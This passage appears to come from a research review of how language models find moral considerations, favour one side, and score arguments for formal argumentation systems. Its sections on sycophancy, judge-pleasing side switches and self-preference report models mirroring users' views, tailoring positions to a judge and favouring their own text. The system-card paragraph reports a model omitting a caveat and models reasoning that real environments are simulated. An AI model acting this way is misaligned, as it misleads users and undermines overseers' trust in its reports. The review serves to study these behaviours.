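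About 39% of the 23,018 criteria concern identifying what is morally relevant. The rest cover whether the reasoning is clear and logical, helps the person decide, and avoids harmful advice. The writers weighted each criterion from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good answer should avoid.

Chiu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge whether each model's reasoning met each criterion. Fourteen models averaged 52.7% on the criteria for identifying considerations, with scores ranging from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for the largest Qwen3 model. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning left out the patients.

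These percentages are hard to interpret as rates of omission, for two reasons. First, the main results grade the models' intermediate reasoning, but for closed models such as Gemini, companies generally release only a summary of it, which can leave out considerations the model raised. Second, the rubrics are meant to include everything that matters, and hardly anyone writing an ordinary answer would cover it all. When philosophers wrote their own high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, the answers averaged 0.53, where 1 is perfect. A second set arguing for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55.

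Response length also affects scores. In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models spell out more of their reasoning and so satisfy more criteria. After correcting the scores for length, they found that the largest model came first in most families.

### Giving models the philosophers' task

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that MoReBench compares a philosopher's checklist with a model's essay. They had models write rubrics for the same dilemmas, using the same instructions the philosophers received, which asked for 20 or more separate criteria. GPT-OSS-120B then checked whether the model's rubric expressed the same underlying point as each human criterion.

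| Model | Score of the model's free answer | Human content captured by the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

A model that omits a consideration from an essay may well include it in a list, so the omission doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. This matters for systems such as ArgLLMs, whose prompts ask for one short argument per side and so leave almost no room for other considerations the model could have listed.

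The size of the effect depends on the model that did the checking. The two columns of the table use different questions. A free answer had to meet the criterion, whereas a list only had to express the same underlying point, even if only as a warning against the opposite mistake. Some of the rise may therefore come from an easier question. Zhu and Lazar describe no comparison of these yes-or-no answers with human judgements, and no control such as checking a rubric written for a different dilemma. Chiu and colleagues did check GPT-OSS-120B against experts, but on whether answers met criteria, not on whether two lists make the same point.

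Another reason for caution is that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured more of the human content than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Listing moral considerations may be easy enough for almost any model, or a list of twenty or more broad criteria may contain something close enough for a lenient judge to answer yes. The table is consistent with both explanations, and an experiment with human judges could distinguish them.

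Zhu and Lazar also report a stricter comparison in an appendix, using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can measure their similarity. At their chosen threshold, only 53.5% of the human concepts had a match among the models' criteria. This measure errs in the other direction, because it can miss matches between sentences that make the same point in different words. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.4 confirmed 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria as the same or nearly the same, and a third of them fell below that threshold. The true coverage is probably between the two figures, but the evidence isn't enough to determine where.

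### Did the models find more than the philosophers?

Across eleven models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 considerations that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only the philosopher had, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They counted a consideration only if the embedding comparison and GPT-5.4 both placed it on the same side, model or philosopher. They chose dilemmas in which the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most unmatched considerations, so the selection favoured the philosophers.

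Longer lists have more room for unique points. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the philosophers wrote about 23 criteria per case and GPT-5.4 wrote about 36. GPT-5.4 also had the highest ratio, 4.44 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 1.63 to 1, and its lists were about as long as the philosophers'.

Many of the extra points also concern how to reason and are not arguments for or against an action. Of the model-only points, 2,559 fell under practical wisdom or framing, which includes criteria such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 542 of the philosophers' points. Another 829 concerned epistemic humility, such as distinguishing facts from assumptions, compared with 285 of the philosophers'. Without these two categories, the models had 2,360 points and the philosophers 1,715, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. The philosophers had slightly more points about consequences, harm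 and benefit, at 917 to 878. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the model-only content may not count as substantive moral considerations.

In one dilemma, the philosopher and GPT-5.4 each raised two points that the other missed and that a careful decision-maker would want to consider. A music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary piece about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The philosopher noted that another journalist might write the piece anyway, and that the rest of the band may be blameless. GPT-5.4 noted that the investigation was still under way and that the journalist, a lifelong fan, might be biased.

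### How specific should a consideration be?

In the last part of the reply, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the human criteria were worded too narrowly, although the instructions had asked for criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 screened all 11,450 criteria for the public half of the dilemmas, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposed changes, and 44% of the criteria were rewritten. The average score of thirteen models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and even Gemma 3 4B, a small model, reached 89.0.

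This is a reasonable criticism of the benchmark, since an answer can be good without making one particular point, but a set of arguments needs particular points. One original criterion required the answer to explain that refusing medication leaves a therapist with no clear path forward. The rewritten version requires the practical implications of declining medication, including its effect on treatment options, so an answer could meet it without mentioning the therapist's difficulty. Similarly, in the care assistant's case, a criterion such as "considers the mother's wishes" could be met even if nobody had mentioned that she refused last week. The rewritten rubrics measure whether a model mentions the right topics, while the original ones come closer to measuring whether it states the facts and reasons an argument would use.

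A system could use the list-writing result by first asking the generator for twenty considerations and then turning them into arguments, though none of these experiments tried this. The system would have to discard items about good reasoning, which neither support nor attack an action, and merge items that repeat each other.

### A narrow range of values

Considerations can also be grouped by the values behind them. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had an average of about 32 comments that gave a verdict and a reason. They reworded the posts and removed any that a model still identified as coming from the forum. For each dilemma, they then asked models for a verdict and a concise reason as many times as there were comments.

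A classifier extracted the values from every reason, and the researchers sorted them into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most frequent values were the same for people and models, including autonomy, care and honesty. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Child welfare, communication and inclusivity were among the values most underrepresented in the models' reasons.

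Some narrowing is unsurprising, because the comparison sets many different people against repeated answers from the same models. Models given a persona with an age and a gender came no closer to human verdicts than the best models without one. Russo and colleagues had more success with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each topic, such as family or work, they estimated how often people invoke each value, then drew a few values at random, weighted by those frequencies, and told the model to use them in its judgement. The share of the top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

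This remedy depends on people having already given their reasons. The frequencies came from all the human comments in the dataset, the same comments used as the standard of comparison. A system facing a new kind of decision would need comments on similar cases. A list of values also does not supply the facts of a case. A model told to consider autonomy might still overlook the mother's refusal, or mention only that adults generally manage their own medicine.

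### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Most test dilemmas are short, and almost every sentence in them matters. In practice, the care assistant would have to find the refusal among notes about meals, visitors and the weather. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such irrelevant detail changes the results. Six models and a group of lay people were given the same tasks, beginning with identifying the morally relevant features of a case. Nearly 600 other lay people then compared pairs of answers.

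Kilov and colleagues first tested six models on twelve dilemmas from earlier publications. Raters judged four of the models better than lay people at picking out relevant features, and none worse. The researchers then used twelve new stories, with morally loaded language removed and the relevant features mixed in with irrelevant details. On these, no model was significantly better than the lay people, and three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated win rate against the human answers fell from 53% to 41%.

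The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several for each story. Style may also have influenced the raters. They did not prefer professional philosophers' answers to those of lay people, so either the philosophers were no better at these stories or the raters could not tell. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better, but testing them on tidy vignettes would not show whether they do. The MoReBench rubrics have the same weakness, since the dilemmas average under 200 words. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas for the same reason.

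### Why the figures differ

The published figures for coverage run from about a third to nearly nine tenths. They answer different questions.

| Source | What counts as one item | Who wrote the reference list | What the model had to write | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | the main argument of an essay | invited writers, about five per debate | varied essays | 50–55% for one model, 73.9% for five |
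| Chiu and colleagues | one criterion for identifying considerations | a philosopher, with a reviewer | reasoning about a dilemma | 32–69% |
| Zhu and Lazar, judged by a model | one criterion of any kind | the same philosophers | a list of 20 or more criteria | 84–89% for three frontier models |
| Zhu and Lazar, by embeddings | one group of similar criteria | the same philosophers | the same kind of list | 53.5% for eleven models together |

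Changing what counts as the same item can change a result by more than any prompt in these studies. Human and model supporting arguments overlapped by 43.8% when Kim and colleagues accepted strong overlap as a match, but by only 9.7% in the same essays when they required equivalence. The right threshold for an argumentation system depends on the graph. "She refused" and "she refused while feverish" overlap strongly, but a system that merged them would lose the objection that the fever weakens the refusal.

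No reference list is complete, so the choice of list affects a model's score. Five columnists leave out things that a sixth would have said, and the philosophers in MoReBench omitted points that models found. A model can therefore score 100% against a short list and still miss a great deal, and a model with a low score may have raised good considerations that weren't on the list. Estimating what both the model and the reference list leave out requires other methods.

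The form of the request also affects what a model leaves out. Asking for a list encourages it to include marginal points, while asking for an essay encourages it to choose among them. For an argument set, a list is usually the better starting point because the formal procedure is supposed to do the choosing, and a model that writes an essay has already decided which considerations deserve space.

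### Coverage and changed verdicts

These coverage figures don't show how often an omission would make a verdict wrong. Suppose a reference list has twenty considerations and a generator finds seventeen, for a coverage of 85%. If the three missing ones all support the winning side, the verdict stands. Now suppose that three of the twenty are critical, meaning that leaving out any one of them would reverse the verdict. If every consideration is equally likely to be missing, the chance that the generator misses at least one of those three is 1 − (17 × 16 × 15)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 40%.

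Models probably miss some considerations more often than others. In Kim and colleagues' debates, the pooled models missed about 2% of the arguments that several writers made and 32% of those that only one made. If a case depends on a fact peculiar to it, as the Jones case does, the decisive consideration may be the kind that models miss most. This is an inference from policy debates that nobody has tested on ethical verdicts. The weights in MoReBench don't settle the matter either, because they record how important a criterion is to a good analysis. Omitting even a critically important point won't change the verdict if the point supports the side that would win anyway.

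The direct test would be to add the missing considerations to an argument set and recompute the verdict. None of the studies above did this, though some observed verdicts changing. When Russo and colleagues gave models values drawn from human comments, the average difference between people and models in the share of "acceptable" verdicts fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the dilemmas where people disagreed most. The specific values seem to have mattered, not just the variation in prompts, because profiles built from six broad moral categories and sampled in the same way brought no improvement. However, the models gave their verdicts directly, without a formal procedure.

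Verdicts can also change while the considerations stay much the same. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added morally irrelevant material to dilemmas. On posts from the same kind of Reddit forum, the moral values in the models' reasoning typically shifted by less than 2%, and the researchers conclude that verdicts generally changed without meaningful changes in moral framing. A list of the considerations a model mentions would not have shown why those verdicts changed.

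The largest changes in people's choices come from a study that added missing options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 dilemmas with two possible actions and added two more to each. One was a compromise that kept something important from each side, and the other reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in a new stakeholder. People then chose one of the added options about 61% of the time. Like the original dilemmas, a set of arguments can cover every reason for and against telling the daughter and still leave out the option of asking the mother again now that her fever has gone.

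Models can supply such options when a prompt asks for them. Choi and colleagues had both people and models write a compromise and a reframed option for 164 of the dilemmas, with a separate prompt for each. In comparisons on a sample of these, evaluators generally preferred the options from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 to the human ones. The human compromises won 29% of their comparisons overall, and the models' won 57% to 58%. Evaluators favored the models less on practicality, and judged human reframed options about as feasible as GPT-5's and more feasible than Qwen's.

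People picked an added option about equally often whether a person or GPT-5 had written it (60% and 62% of the time), but fifteen models picked GPT-5's options twice as often as those written by people (82% and 41%). The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. The prompts also stressed feasibility and resolving conflict, which may have favoured compromises. A different choice is also not necessarily a better one, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers to check it against.

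## Do models argue and score more strongly for the side they favour?

Before researchers can test whether a model writes better arguments for the side it favours, or scores that side more generously, they must ask it directly which side that is. They can then compare its arguments for and against its own answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They call a model's lean its prior belief.

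### Measuring the lean

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions that have no official answer key. Two hundred came from MoralChoice, a collection of scenarios with two possible actions. Another 50 were moral dilemmas from cognitive science, and 50 were contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Each of four models answered every question five times, in at most 50 words and without staying neutral, and its most frequent answer counted as its belief. The models then answered reworded versions, and the researchers dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent, which left 145.

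The results therefore concern questions on which the model firmly favours one side, and some of these questions are easy. One asks whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. Another asks whether a judge should take a bribe, where arguing against the model's lean means defending the bribe.

### Winning debates

On each question, every pair of models debated twice, for 12 debates in each format. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, then decided which answer was right. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's argument for the current round, and both models argued both sides. In sequential debates, the second debater read the first one's argument before writing its own.

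Carro and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. A 200-point lead predicts a win about 76% of the time. In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of +111 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88, and o3 won 80% of the debates between them. They then rated each model separately for debates where it argued for its own answer and debates where it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own answers. The gap also appeared in sequential debates, though it was fairly small for o3 and Gemini.

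In another condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer with no opponent. The judge questioned it and decided after three rounds. Models again won more often when arguing for their own answers, whether they had chosen the side or the researchers had assigned it. The difference was largest for o3.

Speaking second also helped. Each pairing had 290 sequential debates, so the second debater would have won about 145 if order made no difference. In five of the six pairings, it won far more than chance would explain. The second debater can respond to everything the first one writes, and nobody responds to its final turn. A pipeline could create the same advantage if whoever writes one side's arguments sees the other side's first, regardless of which side the model favours.

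Before each sequential debate or consultancy, one model chose which answer to defend. When the prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own answer, the models often switched to the side the judge would presumably favour. In one example, the model put duty above retribution and the prompt described a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. The models rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

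### Better marks for the other side

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for the model's own answer and one against it. Without knowing which was which, GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the model's own answer on relevance, clarity and evidence, but found that they attacked the opponent slightly more. The models won more debates when arguing for their own answers, even though GPT-5-chat rated those arguments lower on three of the four criteria.

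Carro and colleagues suggest a comparison with lying, which takes people more effort than telling the truth and often makes their stories longer and more elaborate. They acknowledge that the comparison may not apply to language models.

The judge's own opinion is a more likely explanation for the wins. In simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides of every question, yet the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same answer in an average of 84.5% of its 24 decisions per question, compared with 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% in consultancy. If the judge usually shared the debaters' views, the debaters would win more often when arguing for their own view, regardless of how well they argued. Carro and colleagues think the judge's beliefs played a substantial role, but they did not measure those beliefs.

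The merits of the two sides could have the same effect as a model's belief. The four models seem to have agreed on most questions, since the researchers could group the questions by the moral rule the models put first. The favoured side was then usually the same for every debater, and often easier to defend. Having both models argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it can't separate the effect of a model's belief from that of the position's strength. The strength of the position might also explain the marks, because a model defending a bribe may need more evidence and rebuttal to make a case at all.

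Debaters had instructions to persuade a judge who held the conflicting outlook, but the real judge had instructions to remain objective. A model defending its own answer was therefore writing for a reader described as disagreeing with it, which may have affected how it argued.

Researchers could separate these explanations by using questions on which the debaters disagree with each other and measuring the judge's answer before the debate. Without these steps, the experiment gives only weak evidence that models argue better for the side they favour, though much stronger evidence that they win more often on that side.

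### How the scoring method changes the verdict

An argumentation system could take its base scores from either kind of judgement. Suppose the care assistant's generator favours telling the daughter and writes one argument for telling her, H (her mother's health), and one against, R (her mother's refusal). A scorer compares the two for clarity and relevance and, like GPT-5-chat, rates the argument against the generator's favoured side slightly higher. If H gets 0.70 and R gets 0.75, the root ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475 and the assistant does not tell the daughter.

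Suppose the designer instead turns the same two arguments into debates and uses each side's share of wins as its base score. If telling the daughter wins 60% of the debates, H gets 0.6 and R gets 0.4. The root's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, and the assistant tells her. The lean appears only in the debates, although the arguments are the same in both cases.

ArgLLMs score each argument on its own, which Carro and colleagues did not test. The result probably depends on what the scorer is asked to rate. The scorer's opinion of the conclusion can have little effect on a rating of clarity. But ArgLLM scorers are asked to rate correctness, so one that already favours telling the daughter can more easily mark R down. A designer who wants to detect a lean should therefore test the exact scoring method the system uses.

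### How reliable are ratings of strength?

People often rate an argument as stronger when they like its conclusion, which is one form of motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of motivated reasoning in American politics with ten models. In two of the studies, participants rated the strength of arguments on subjects such as oil drilling and tax cuts from 1 to 7. The experimenters varied what participants read, for example by saying that the parties were sharply divided on the issue.

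For each version of a study, the researchers subtracted the average rating of the arguments against from the average rating of the arguments in favour. They then compared the models' results with people's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.52 in one study and from −0.08 to 0.18 in the other, which is little better than chance.

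Disagreeing with people may not be a fault here, because the original studies were designed to show that partisanship distorts people's ratings. More worrying for argumentation systems is a second comparison, in which Pate and colleagues checked whether participants supported a policy more when they rated the arguments for it as stronger. The correlations were 0.79 and 0.90 for people, while for models they ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. Models may reasonably draw on more than the arguments they are given, but their ratings predicted their own conclusions less well than people's ratings predicted theirs.

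These results suggest noise more than a consistent lean, but noise can change a close verdict. One step on a seven-point scale is about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. If H scores 0.7 and R scores 0.8, marking R down by one step lowers it to about 0.63, and the assistant tells the daughter. Only three of the ten models answered often enough in all four studies for a fair comparison. Most of the models tested were small or older, so newer ones may rate arguments more consistently.

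Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a more recent model, measures motivated reasoning. Automated investigators ran about 4,100 tests on each model, and one score measured how far the model skewed its reading of evidence or instructions towards a conclusion it had a stake in. Mythos 5.1 did this less than Mythos 5 and about as much as Claude Opus 5. The main concern was models reasoning their way to the conclusion that a real environment was simulated, which is quite different from rating arguments about a patient's privacy. Anthropic also examined an early version's internal activity and found signs of an important caveat that the model left out of its response.

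### Do models favour their own text?

A scorer might also prefer an argument because it wrote it. The evidence on this self-preference conflicts. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias either way. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that models preferred model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

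Part of the disagreement may come from style and from what the judge is told about the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a common list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Models can sometimes recognise their own writing without a label. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted even when judges used detailed criteria, and was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

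Self-preference matters little if one model writes every argument, because it raises the scores on both sides. Raising all three scores in the care assistant's graph by 0.05 raises the root's score only from 0.39 to 0.40. Self-preference matters more when the arguments have different authors. Suppose the model writes H and C, and a nurse adds the refusal, R. The scorer would have to cut R's score from 0.8 to 0.25 to reverse the verdict. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour only 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. A label effect of that size would change only very close verdicts. However, Kim and colleagues' evaluators showed a much stronger preference for model-written essays over human ones.

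### Leaning towards the user

Models may also lean towards the user's view. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, several of them from 2026, on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including euthanasia, animal testing, vaccines and pension reform. For each topic, Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, one who opposed it and one who was undecided.

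In each five-turn conversation, the user either repeatedly asked for the model's opinion or argued with growing intensity without ever asking for it. Another model judged which side the final reply endorsed. Nogueira and colleagues counted a topic as mirrored if the model endorsed the position when the user supported it and rejected it when the user opposed it. The median model mirrored the user on 50.0% of topics when asked for its opinion and on 78.9% when the user argued.

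| Model | Topics mirrored when asked for an opinion | Topics mirrored under sustained argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |

The judge treated conceding the user's points as a sign of endorsement, so some of this mirroring may be politeness towards a good argument. Single results are also noisy, since about a fifth of the 148 conversations that the researchers repeated ended with a different verdict. But the wide differences between models suggest that training can reduce mirroring.

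A generator usually writes its arguments in one reply, so results from the first turn are more relevant to it than results from the fifth. In Nogueira and colleagues' sample of 300 conversations, the model's first reply matched the user's side in 22% of cases when the user asked for an opinion and in 41% when the user argued. By the fifth turn, the figures were 71% and 78%. If a nurse opens by arguing that the daughter has a right to know, the generator may already favour the nurse's side in its first reply. This is an inference, because the study measured the models' positions and not the balance of their arguments.

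Designers could remove the nurse's opinion and give the generator only the facts, but rewording a case can itself change a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from the kind of Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used. The models blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or declined to decide. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, while trivial edits changed about 7.5%.

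Models did not always side with the narrator, either. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the posts, this kind of self-justification slightly increased blame for the narrator.

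### Stating the verdict first

A model that states its verdict before its reasons may choose reasons that fit the verdict. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts changed on a set of 100 unaltered posts, compared with about 8% when they repeated an identical prompt. In a larger sample that included edited posts, models blamed both parties or neither in 20.5% of verdicts when they explained first, compared with 15.2% when they gave the verdict first.

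This does not establish that early commitment biases the verdict. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts even though the order stayed the same. Layout changes may therefore alter moral verdicts whether or not they affect commitment. The experiment also doesn't show which order gives better verdicts. Models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

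ArgLLM prompts ask for an argument on each side without first asking for a verdict, so they avoid the most obvious form of early commitment. A chat assistant commits early if it advises telling the daughter before it lists the arguments for and against. Using the model's own answer to set the root claim's starting score also introduces an early verdict, even if the arguments are balanced.

### Developers' tests of even treatment

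AI companies test for one-sidedness mainly on political topics. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. The current version has 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A Claude model checks whether the two responses have similar depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the tested model refused to help.

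Fortune (2025) reported the first scores for even-handedness: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Some of the improvement was on requests to persuade the user of a position, the task most like writing arguments for a formal procedure. One measure in OpenAI's October 2025 test of political bias is asymmetric coverage, where a response emphasises one perspective and leaves out others.

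High scores on these tests may not carry over to ethical cases, because companies work specifically on political balance. According to Fortune, Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and trains it not to sway users on high-stakes political questions. A generator asked about an elderly woman's medicine may not treat the question as one that calls for balance. Behaviour also varies by topic. When Nogueira and colleagues asked nine large models directly for their opinions, most supported same-sex marriage whatever the user thought, but nearly all mirrored the user's view on euthanasia.

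Equal treatment can also be the wrong standard. Models score well on political tests when their responses are of similar quality on both sides, but in an ethical case one side may have much better reasons. A generator that made inventing certifications sound as reasonable as telling the truth would do well on a paired test even though its arguments would be one-sided.

Paired prompts could still help if the cases varied too. A tester could ask for arguments for and against telling the daughter in both the Smith household, where the mother has said nothing, and the Jones household, where she has refused. The case against telling should be stronger for the Joneses. If the scores hardly differ between the two families, and the case for telling scores higher in both, the generator or the scorer probably favours telling regardless of the facts.

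## Does the formal step correct the model's lean or pass it on?

A model's lean can enter the verdict through the arguments it writes, the scores it gives them, and the root claim's starting score. The formal step might still help if working through the arguments moves the verdict away from a mistaken first answer. To test this, researchers need questions with known answers so they can compare the accuracy of the computed verdict with that of the model's direct answer.

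### Checking factual claims

Freedman and colleagues made this comparison for ArgLLMs in a paper released in 2024 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They turned existing question collections into three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board examinations. As baselines, they asked each model directly whether the claim was true, asked it for a confidence score from 0 to 100, or let it reason step by step before answering. The table averages results across the seven models they tested on all three sets.

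| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Confidence score | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 1 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 2 | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| ArgLLM, model's own starting score, depth 1 | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| ArgLLM, model's own starting score, depth 2 | 73% | 65% | 58% |

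ArgLLMs were less accurate on average than all three simpler methods when the root started at 0.5, but did about as well as them when it started at the model's own confidence in the claim.

The confidence score is the most useful comparison because its prompt is almost identical to the one that sets the root's starting score, so the difference between the two results shows what the arguments added. Across all three sets, the confidence score alone was right 65.7% of the time. Adding arguments gave 66.0% at depth 1 and 65.4% at depth 2. The arguments may have changed many verdicts, but they corrected about as many as they made wrong. The effect also varied by model, with arguments raising Mixtral's accuracy on TruthfulClaim from 77% to 81% and lowering Mistral's on MedClaim from 57% to 53%.

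### Predicting who won a debate

Han and colleagues tested newer models on 2,186 yes-or-no items from six collections, including online debates, live debates with audience votes, Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. Each model read a transcript without the outcome and judged whether a claim such as "the petitioner wins" was true. The answer key recorded who won, which may differ from who was right.

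They compared ArgLLMs with their own method, Qnt-Arg, which bases its arguments on what the real speakers said. The full version of Qnt-Arg takes its starting score from Perplexity Decider, a separate "decision model" that scores a set of given answers instead of writing text. All the argument-based results below are for depth 2.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generator's direct answer | 74.4% |
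| Majority of five answers from the generator | 76.4% |
| Decision model's direct answer | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg, neutral start, one score per argument | 72.4% |
| Qnt-Arg, neutral start, separate scores for argument and relation | 74.8% |
| Qnt-Arg, generator's own starting score | 75.3% |
| Qnt-Arg, decision model's starting score | 78.4% |

Using the speakers' statements made the largest difference. ArgLLM and the simplest version of Qnt-Arg both start at 0.5 and give each argument a single score, but Qnt-Arg, which uses the statements, was nearly eight points more accurate. Its graphs also contain more arguments, which may account for part of the gain.

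Accuracy also depended on the starting score. Replacing the decision model's score with 0.5 lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 74.8%, about the same as the accuracy of the generator's direct answer. The decision model was right 77.0% of the time without any arguments, so the argument graph added 1.4 points, or 31 items out of 2,186. When the generator supplied the starting score, Qnt-Arg was less accurate than asking the generator five times and taking the majority answer.

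The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. When its confidence was at least 0.8, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Han and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy on these items by 0.63 percentage points. That implies there were about 1,270 items, so the arguments changed fewer than 5% of the confident answers.

In one case the formal step did overturn a mistaken answer. The decision model gave a score of only 0.385 to the claim that the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport had gained more audience support. The formal step raised the score to 0.526, which gave the right verdict. The score would have ended at 0.492 without two rebuttals, made on the grounds that the opponents' emotional anecdotes were weak evidence and unlikely to win over undecided voters.

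The calculation itself also seems to have helped. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the same arguments and asked it to decide, it was right 73.9% of the time. Adding the graph, the scores and the decision model's starting score raised this to 75.1%, still below the 78.4% from DF-QuAD. Models seem to weigh arguments differently from a formal rule. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' rankings of the arguments in debates with those from QuAD, a semantics closely related to DF-QuAD. On short debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 with worked examples, where 1 is complete agreement.

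### The starting score in an ethical case

None of these tasks is an ethical decision. A claim about Kepler is true or false and a debate has a recorded winner, so researchers can count correct answers to check whether using the model's starting score helps. On factual questions, it probably helps because the score reflects knowledge that a few short arguments leave out. On an ethical question, such as whether the care assistant should tell the daughter, the score is the model's lean, and researchers have no answer key to check whether using it improves the verdict.

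The care assistant's graph shows how much the starting score can matter. With all three arguments, the attack exceeds the support by 0.22. Without the mother's refusal, R, the support exceeds the attack by 0.10.

| Starting score for "tell the daughter" | Final score with the refusal | Final score without the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23, don't tell | 0.37, don't tell |
| 0.5 | 0.39, don't tell | 0.55, tell |
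| 0.7 | 0.55, tell | 0.73, tell |

The refusal changes the verdict only if the starting score is between about 0.44 and 0.64. Outside that range, the assistant does what the model initially favoured. At a starting score of 0.9, the attack would have to exceed the support by more than 0.44 to reverse the verdict.

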